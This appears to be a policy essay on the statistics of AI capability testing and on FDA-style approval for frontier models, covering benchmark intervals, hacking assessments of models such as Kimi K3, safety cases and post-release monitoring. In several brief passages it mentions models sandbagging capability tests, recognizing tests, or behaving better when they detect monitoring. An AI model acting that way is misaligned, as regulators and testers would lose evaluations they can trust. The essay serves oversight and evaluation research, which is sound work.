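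Many testers calculate the standard error by dividing the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST notes that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. CAISI's 2-point margin for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond matches this formula's result for one attempt at each of 198 questions, so it suits a claim about the model's accuracy on similar science questions.

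The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change how models rank. When the NIST team analyzed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on the benchmark, even though a buyer would have little reason to expect it to do better on new questions.

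### What mixed models add

The guide also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. The technique is "mixed" because it estimates one fixed ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws, typically from a bell curve. It is "generalized" because it converts the difference, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1.

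The bell curve represents the wider class of questions. To estimate generalized accuracy, an analyst calculates how often a model of a given ability would succeed across the whole curve, including at difficulties that no question in the benchmark has. In NIST's data, this gave nearly the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The added precision comes from making more assumptions, including that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which would fit badly if half the questions were trivial and the other half nearly impossible. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST says this can also expose faults in a benchmark's design.

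The estimated difficulties are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If nearly every model gets a question labeled easy wrong, the question is worth checking, because the answer key may be wrong.

GLMMs also separate the two kinds of variation in the example above. The models that NIST studied averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about small tables of data and logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions varied more in difficulty, and the models answered each one more consistently across repeated attempts. A user could therefore learn which table questions a model gets wrong and avoid them. For the logic questions, asking several times and taking the most common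 answer may help more.

No statistical technique can correct for a benchmark whose questions don't resemble the ones people care about. GPQA consists of questions chosen because experts could answer them and most non-experts couldn't. If a drug company's questions are mostly routine, or depend on its own unpublished data, even a very narrow confidence interval on a GPQA score would describe performance on the wrong class of questions. Contamination causes a similar problem, because a model that has memorized the benchmark's questions will do worse on others of the same kind.

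### One number for each model

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI uses a close relative of the mixed model called item response theory. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same answers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is:

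p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty and 0% as it falls further below. CAISI estimates θ and δ by computing the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks.

CAISI then converts θ into points, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance of completing a task has odds of 1 to 1, so another 400 points would raise its odds to 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. The same gain would raise a chance of 1% to about 9%, and a chance of 91% to 99%. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

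In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI gave these scores, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, and CAISI treated the two models as similar.

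The overall scores don't show what each model is good at. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 46% to 32% on hacking puzzles and by 60% to 44% on PortBench, the private software test. But V4 Pro was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests, scoring 97% to Opus 4.6's 92% on one of them. CAISI's equation can't represent this pattern, because it gives a model with a higher θ a better chance at every task. If all the problems on that mathematics test were equally hard, V4 Pro's 97% and Opus 4.6's overall lead of 199 points would predict a score of about 99% for Opus 4.6. The test has only 30 problems, so luck may explain some of the difference. Still, a school choosing a mathematics tutor would learn more from the three mathematics scores than from the overall ones.

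The overall score also depends on how much each subject counts. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An agency that worries about cyberattacks would presumably give hacking much more than a fifth of the weight. CAISI dealt with this in its later assessment of GLM-5.2 by calculating a separate score for hacking. The model matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking, but only GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall.

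Some of the figures behind the scores are estimates. CAISI got V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles by running only some of them and using the item response model to estimate the results on the rest. This saves money and works well if V4 Pro's strengths follow the usual pattern, but the estimate would be too low if V4 Pro were unusually good at the kinds of puzzle that CAISI skipped.

### How many months behind

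Few officials know what 460 points mean, so CAISI also converts scores into time. For each country, it draws a straight trend line through the models that outscored all of that country's earlier models. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how many months one country is behind the other.

By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, performing about as well as GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own data, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both results could be accurate, because they came from different benchmarks. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report and had an obvious interest in the result. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public, so its figure deserves more trust.

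The disagreement also shows that the interval covers little of the uncertainty. If GPT-5 and V4 Pro were equally capable, the American frontier rose 460 points in about eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals about two weeks, while the choice of benchmarks changed the answer by six months. Anyone who claims that a model is "eight months behind" should therefore always specify which tasks it is behind on.

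AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the same thing within a single field. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that the model performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's cyber ranges, where an attack takes many steps, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. A criminal who wants help with one step of an attack might care about the four-month gap, while a company worried about fully automated break-ins might care about the seven-month gap.

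CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17, 2026, and rated it the most capable open-weight model in that field, as Fasano and colleagues report. Using its own index, the research organization Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A single benchmark suggests a smaller lag. Z.ai's launch results put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to news.baeke.info (2026). That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3 came out. But Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately, and differences in how they ran it could shift the scores by a few points, enough to change the estimated lag by weeks.

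A lag in months gives the age of the American model that a Chinese model has matched, and the next lag may be longer or shorter. The lag also depends on which American models are in the comparison. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro covers publicly released models, so the gap to the best models inside American companies was probably larger.

### Kimi K3: 41 flaws and ten runs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on July 23. They ran only a few of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The results illustrate which claims a small set of tests can and cannot support.

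On ExploitBench, K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3's credit came from the earlier steps of an attack. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the victim's machine, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

K3's 41 failures don't prove that it can't write a full exploit. If the 41 flaws were a random sample and K3's true success rate were 7%, it would still fail on all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher. The usual two-sided 95% interval extends to 8.6%.

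However, all 41 flaws are in Chrome's V8, so they aren't a random sample. Google's engineers and many outside researchers constantly search V8 for weaknesses, and it has strong defenses. Old software on a small company's server may be much easier to exploit, so K3's success rate there could be far higher than 7%.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Since one attempt reached step 32, the other nine must have averaged about 15.

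One success in ten attempts gives an estimated success rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. That range is too wide for many decisions. If a criminal uses the model to attack 20 similar networks and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 6% at a true rate of 0.3%, 88% at 10%, and almost 100% at 45%.

The ten attempts still show that K3 is probably less reliable at this than the best models. Two earlier models had completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for 7 successes runs from 35% to 93%, which overlaps with K3's, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. If K3 and that model were equally good, a gap as large as 7 to 1 would occur only about 2% of the time. A gap as large as 6 to 1 would occur about 6% of the time, so it is weaker evidence.

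More attempts would narrow the interval. About 35 would be enough to estimate a true success rate of 10% to within roughly 10 points either way. But if all the attempts were on the same network, The Last Ones, the testers would learn hardly anything about how K3's success rate varies from one network to another. They would have to build more networks to measure that variation.

A single success is enough to justify a firm claim about what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. No number of failures could have shown with the same confidence that it can't. The evaluators also described how the test range differs from a real company's network. Nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its designers deliberately left a way through.

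Here is how far each result goes:

| Result | What someone can rely on | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 full exploits in 41 tasks | K3 is far behind the best models at attacking V8 | K3 can't write a full exploit |
| 1 takeover in 10 attempts | K3 can sometimes take over a small, undefended network | K3 would succeed against 10% of small companies |
| Average of step 17 of 32 | K3 gets further than GLM-5.2 on this network | K3 can do half the work of any attack |

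The two institutes also estimated an overall hacking score for K3 from ExploitBench alone. Its interval is wider than those of other models, as it should be with only 41 tasks, but it probably still understates the uncertainty. The item response model assumes that skill at attacking a browser carries over to every other kind of hacking, and the interval doesn't account for how wrong that assumption might be.

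### Two scores for the same model

The K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 24%. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither document explains the difference, which is about 17 of the test's 656 flags.

Chance might explain the gap between the two scores. If both have a standard error of 0.9 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and the gap is about twice that. A change in the set-up is at least as likely an explanation. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for the GLM-5.2 assessment, and the joint team may have used another version or counted repeated attempts differently. According to news.baeke.info, Z.ai's launch material for GLM-5.3 gives its predecessor 24.4%, so the joint team's settings may have been closer to Z.ai's,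 though this could be a coincidence.

The gap between GLM-5.2's two scores is small, but it matters when someone combines the reports. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points when both scores come from the joint assessment. A reader who takes GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report would get a lead of almost 11 points, a third larger. Testers can prevent this error by adding a sentence that explains why a published score has changed. Until they do, readers can avoid it by comparing only scores from the same report.

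### Best performance and dependable performance

In October 2026, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success makes sense when assessing a threat, but the count rises with the number of attempts, so the claim should state how many attempts were made.

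Someone who wants to use a model for work needs to know how often it fails. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind and colleagues measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, colors or the order of the clauses.

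The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models. They used the six answers to calculate the chance that four picked at random would all be correct. They then multiplied these chances for the four questions in a family to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right.

This measure is very sensitive to occasional mistakes. If a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake, 23 of its 24 answers are correct, or 96%. But for the question with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave the mistake out, so the family's score is 33%.

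The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be right, they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Requiring this consistency widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

These consistency scores can't be calculated from the single-try scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. An employer can plan around questions that a model gets wrong every time, but not around questions that it gets right only some of the time. Across all 18 models, which tried each question six times, each kind accounted for about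 half of the shortfall.

The exam includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so it is harder for AI than a random selection of easy questions would be. The 86% therefore doesn't mean that the best models fail at 14% of simple jobs. Individual volunteers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a smaller share than the best models did on a single try across the whole exam. The volunteers answered each question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

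Some failures had nothing to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. That is right for a claim about how useful the product is, but 67.4% is the better figure for a claim about what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

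A model's reliability also depends on the kind of question. Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of the families in mathematics and step-by-step procedures entirely right, but only 69.9% of those in vision. A company could therefore rely on it much more to check invoices as text than to count boxes in photographs.

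Dependability also varies with the settings. Many models let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering, and longer reasoning costs more. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low reduced its consistency score from 80.5% to 63.1%, and its score in mathematics and procedures from 97.5% to 55.1%. If a company approves the model based on the high-effort results and then lowers the setting to save money, it needs to test the model again.

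## What an approval decision would need from the tests

When UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 could take over a small, undefended network, no American or British official had the job of deciding whether its developer could release the model. Approval regulation would give a regulator that job. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A duty to report test results, like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, is not enough, because a company can report alarming results and release the model anyway.

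The institute's 2024 strategy compared AI with medicines and aviation, and some people now want to copy how those industries work. In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying a process for releasing risky models only "after they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called for the same thing in October. He noted that drug companies spend about $1 billion to convince the FDA, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

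The power to refuse approval also improves the tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company that needs permission will test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. It also has a reason to behave well after one product is approved, because it will soon need permission for the next.

### How drugs and airliners win approval

A drug company first tests a drug on animals and needs the FDA's permission before giving it to people. Phase I trials test for basic harm, usually in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. The company then submits a huge file of results, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug. The agency can also change the label, order more trials after approval or take the drug off the market.

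This works partly because the dangers are familiar. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so regulators know to look there and have decades of data on the effects of liver damage. AI red teams mostly try attacks somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

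An aircraft maker needs approval for its design (a type certificate) and for manufacturing copies of it (a production certificate). For each system, engineers list the ways it could fail, judge how serious each failure would be and show that the worst ones are extremely rare. The usual target for a failure that could cause a fatal accident is one in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this target comes from allowing all the systems together to cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, then dividing that allowance equally among about 100 different failures that could each cause one.

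Nobody could test for that directly, since three billion hours without a failure would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers instead test the parts and use the results to calculate how often the whole aircraft would fail. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and can land with either. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A manufacturer can check the 100,000-hour figure by running 100 copies of the system for about four months. But the calculation is wrong if one event can disable both systems, as happened in 1989 when a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa.

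AI developers can't yet make such calculations with any confidence. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 99%. If they fail independently, 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. But a request that disguises its purpose may be more likely to get past both. If half of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 1 in 200 gets past both.

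Aviation has a more useful precedent for risks that nobody can calculate. Evacuations happen in so many ways that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't assign a probability to the failures that matter for escape slides and emergency lighting. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). An AI regulator that can't estimate the odds of misuse could likewise require protections such as complete logs and a monitor that can stop an agent.

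The table compares what regulators of drugs and airliners have with what an AI regulator would have today:

| What a decision needs | Drugs | Airliners | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A molecule for stated uses | A design, plus each approved change | A model version, but no rule for when changes make it a new product |
| A threshold | Benefits outweigh the risks for these patients | Limits on how often each kind of failure may happen | Scores, but no agreed score that would stop a release |
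| A standard of proof | Controlled trials | Analysis, tests and design rules | Margins of error for narrow tasks, but no agreed level of confidence |
| Somebody who bears the burden | The company | The manufacturer | Usually nobody |
| A decision-maker | The FDA | The FAA, which delegates some work | Usually the developer |
| Conditions | Labels, prescriptions, further trials | Maintenance and operating limits | Mostly whatever the developer chooses |
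| A way to withdraw approval | The FDA can remove the drug | The FAA can ground the aircraft | The developer can switch off a closed model; nobody can recall downloaded weights |

### The product and the threshold

A chemist can say exactly which molecule the FDA approved. A frontier model is harder to define because other companies can give it new tools or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Either change can make the model more dangerous without changing its name. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator would have to decide whether a model that closely resembles an approved one counts as new.

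One way around this is to approve uses instead of models. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, argues that the FDA's approach fits applications best, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does its job. A hospital's agent for answering patients' messages is much easier to validate than the model underneath it. But approving applications wouldn't stop a criminal from using the general model directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommends one approval gate for the model and a second for high-risk applications. This division is sensible because the first regulator can test whether the model helps with attacks, and the second can check the medical advice.

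Lawmakers would also have to say which models need approval. Many rules have used the amount of computing that goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because it is easy to measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this measure is becoming a weaker basis for rules as developers find other ways to improve their models. A cheap capability test would be a better way to decide which models need a full review. For example, the review could cover any model that solves more than a set share of private hacking tasks. Someone other than the developer should run the test, because the developer might be tempted to make its model do badly.

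Testing can't determine how much danger is acceptable. Testers and the police could estimate how much a model would increase the danger of attacks on water companies, but whether its benefits justify that increase is a political question. NIST leaves that decision to each developer, whereas a regulator would have to publish one limit for all developers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are modeled on biosafety levels, which specify how a laboratory should handle a given germ. Setting the levels would be easiest for cyberattacks, where the tests are most developed, and very hard for loss of control.

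### How much proof is enough

Suppose a regulator will approve an agent only if the developer shows, with 95% confidence, that it harms outsiders in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n harmless runs in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The developer needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If the agent does harm in one run, the developer needs about 4,740 runs in all, rather than 3,000, to show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. At $25 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $75,000, which any frontier developer can afford. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million runs without harm and cost $75 million.

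The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer might run 30 tasks 100 times each and count them as 3,000 trials. If the agent's behavior depends mainly on the task, this is closer to 30 trials, which would show only that the rate is below about 10%. The result also means little if the agent recognizes the tests, and it doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

Who has to prove what can matter more than the number of trials. Drug companies usually have to show that their product works, so a small, sloppy trial tends to hurt them because it may miss a real benefit. An AI developer wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so it benefits from a weak test that may miss a real danger. A regulator who copied the drug rules without accounting for this difference would reward weak tests.

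Approval can depend on who bears the burden of proof, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices shows. Its results were compatible with AI models lowering the share of people who finished the work by 9 percentage points or raising it by 6. If the regulator had to prove that the models helped, it would have to approve them. If the developer had to prove that the models raised the share by less than 5 points, the developer would fail and need a larger trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends putting the burden on developers, as the FDA does. This also makes sense because developers control access to the model and can best afford the tests.

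Even a good test will make many mistakes if dangerous models are rare. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test is right 90% of the time about both kinds:

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous models | 45 | 5 |
| 950 harmless models | 95 | 855 |

A regulator who follows the test will approve 5 dangerous models and refuse 95 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. Refusing all 140 is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a harmless one (95 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.1). That is plainly true of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it may not be true of one that writes slightly more convincing spam.

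A second test can reduce the false alarms. If the regulator refuses only models that fail two independent tests, each right 90% of the time, it will refuse about 10 harmless models instead of 95, but it will approve about 10 dangerous ones instead of 5. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the regulator needs a better test.

Nobody knows how many frontier models are dangerous or how often the tests are right. Testers could estimate the tests' accuracy by secretly training some models to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then asking another team to find it. If the team caught 9 out of 10, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even with that uncertainty, a regulator should want this exercise before relying on any test to refuse or approve a product.

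### Proving that a model can't do something

A successful break-in proves that a model can hack into a computer system, but a model that fails every test might still have succeeded with another prompt, tool or budget. Developers of early models could cite failures at easier tasks as evidence that the models lacked this ability. The best models can now do those hacking tasks, so their developers have to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using the models to break into systems, which is harder to prove.

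A negative result can become outdated even if the model's weights don't change. If somebody builds a better scaffold or finds a new jailbreak, a model that failed at a task in March may succeed in June. FDA approval of a pill lasts longer because people don't keep finding ways to make the same pill more potent.

A regulator could require new tests according to what has changed:

- New weights, including any fine-tuning by the developer, would call for the cheap capability tests again, and for the expensive ones if the scores have moved.
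- New tools, such as a browser or a command line, would call for the agent and hijacking tests.
- A change to the filters would call for new attacks on the safeguards.
- A much larger budget or longer reasoning would call for a repeat of the tasks that the model failed before.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document the changes they expect to make in the first risk assessment. A regulator could approve some of these changes in advance, so that a developer wouldn't need permission for every small update. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can change them without telling the developer. A regulator would have to judge those models before release as if someone had already fine-tuned them and removed their refusals.

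### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is safe enough, so some researchers want developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965.

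A safety case for a model that might help the gang attack the water company could start with the claim that releasing the model will not raise amateurs' success rate above 15%. The developer would then divide this into smaller claims: that its safeguards block most of the gang's requests, that it notices repeated attempts and closes the account before an attack succeeds, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A reviewer might accept the claim about blocking requests but reject the one about closing accounts, because the developer takes three days to close an account and the attack takes two.

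This is more useful than a folder of scores because it shows which result the decision depends on, but it is easy to do badly. In one template that Feakins and colleagues examined, the developer claims that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

They mainly criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, so that a model counts as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. They want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. For instance, it might explain why the developer left certain biology papers out of the training data. That would help a regulator because design choices are evidence that doesn't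 depend on the model behaving normally in a test.

Safety cases face two serious objections. First, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power assume clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI systems lack. The paper offers a reusable template to deal with this, but a template can't supply missing knowledge about how models fail. Second, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that writing safety cases distorts their thinking. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a rubber stamp, but reply that building a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk all along.

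Greenblatt's worry is reasonable, since a company that wants approval will look for reasons why it should be granted. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument and by publishing the parts that don't help attackers. Part of this is already law in Europe, where companies must explain in a report why they decided to go ahead with a release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

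### The decision-maker and the conditions

Whoever decides on approval needs enough experts to challenge the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as a comparison, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. With $10 million a year, the US AI Safety Institute could advise a regulator on some tests but could hardly review every frontier model and every major update.

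A regulator that lacks experts may rely on those in industry. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft companies check compliance on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, it faced severe criticism for how much it had delegated to Boeing. Congress changed the rules in 2020, and the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on clearly documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond. Expertise in AI is even more concentrated in companies than expertise in aviation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay better than the government, but AI developers might gain too much influence over it.

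Regulators could have more options than approving or rejecting a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which they could also order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. They could approve a model for sale through an interface but not for release as open weights, or let only verified security companies use its hacking abilities. The institute's practice of testing models with and without safeguards is a good basis for such conditions because it shows which safeguards the approval depends on.

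### Watching a model after release

Some failures are too rare to find before release. If an agent does serious harm in 1 run in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that 3,000 test runs will miss it. If people then start the agent a million times a day, it will do serious harm about ten times a day. An approval based on tests therefore needs somebody to notice those cases after release.

CAISI examined this problem in NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six kinds, illustrated below with examples for a hospital's agent that answers patients' messages.

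| Kind of monitoring | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Its answers get worse after an update |
| Operations | It stops working on busy mornings |
| Human factors | Nurses stop checking its drafts |
| Security | A stranger's message makes it send out patients' records |
| Compliance | It keeps records longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Patients at many hospitals put off seeing a doctor |

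Most of these would be hard to catch today. Rao and colleagues found widespread uncertainty about what to measure and no trusted standards for monitoring. Checking whether answers are getting worse requires the right answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that built a product on it shares that information. Reading patients' conversations would help, but patients have good reason to object. Some models may also behave better when they detect monitoring.

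Incident reporting is just as patchy. Databases use different criteria, no central body collects the reports, and workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behavior as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to report facts that make them look bad. A regulator could change this by making incident reporting a condition of approval, with a deadline and a fine for missing it.

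It would have to enforce the condition, though. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the further research that companies had promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments, or 31%. Models often last only about a year, so a developer that delays its study that long may never have to finish it.

An approval should also state what would suspend it. For the hospital's agent, that might be one confirmed leak of patients' records, or a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to make developers and hosting sites restrict or retire a model that does harm. A developer could do this to a closed model within minutes, although companies that rely on it would need a replacement. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, removing it from the main hosting sites would only slow its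 spread. This is a strong reason to require more proof before a developer releases a model's weights than before it offers the same model through an interface.

### Approve first, or learn first?

Supporters of approval can argue that it is the only one of these approaches that acts before irreversible harm occurs, since a fine can't undo deaths or recall a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the companies racing to sell their products currently also decide whether those products are safe. Even a company that takes safety seriously may release a model early if it expects a rival to do so. Requiring every company to get approval before release would reduce that pressure.

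A US approval decision would not bind developers in other countries. If foreign open-weight models match the best American ones in hacking after four to seven months, refusing to approve an American model may delay the danger by only that long. But a few months can be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws that the model found.

Opponents respond that delays also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recalls that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it, and argues that such delays have caused thousands of deaths. Officials are too cautious because they get the blame for a harmful drug but rarely for deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented. The essay adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are replaced within 10 to 15 months.

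That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the 10 to 15 years include the research and trials as well as the FDA's review. But even a three-month review would use up 20–30% of a model's useful life, and a large company could bear that delay more easily than a start-up. A regulator could limit the damage by reviewing only the most capable models, testing them while the developer finishes its own work, and committing to a deadline.

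The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike, which is especially worrying for products that produce speech. The essay against an "FDA for AI" argues that such an agency might violate the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it would not, because an approval process would give developers enough legal safeguards. Cato's objection is stronger the more a decision depends on officials' judgment. Whatever the courts decide, fixed tests, published limits and written reasons would make political refusals easier to detect.

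The best argument for starting with voluntary standards is that the science isn't ready. If regulators had written a test into law in 2024, every model might pass it by now. The history of drug regulation supports some patience. The federal government could remove bad drugs from sale from 1906, but it didn't review new drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. Better trials and statistics made the stricter rules possible. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges serious consideration of approval for frontier AI, lists preparations that should come first.

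But scandals drove those changes as well as science. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress required safety reviews the following year. Carpenter and Ezell, who recommend learning from lighter rules, admit this is a poor plan for the worst risks, because a society may not recover from the disaster it would need to learn from.

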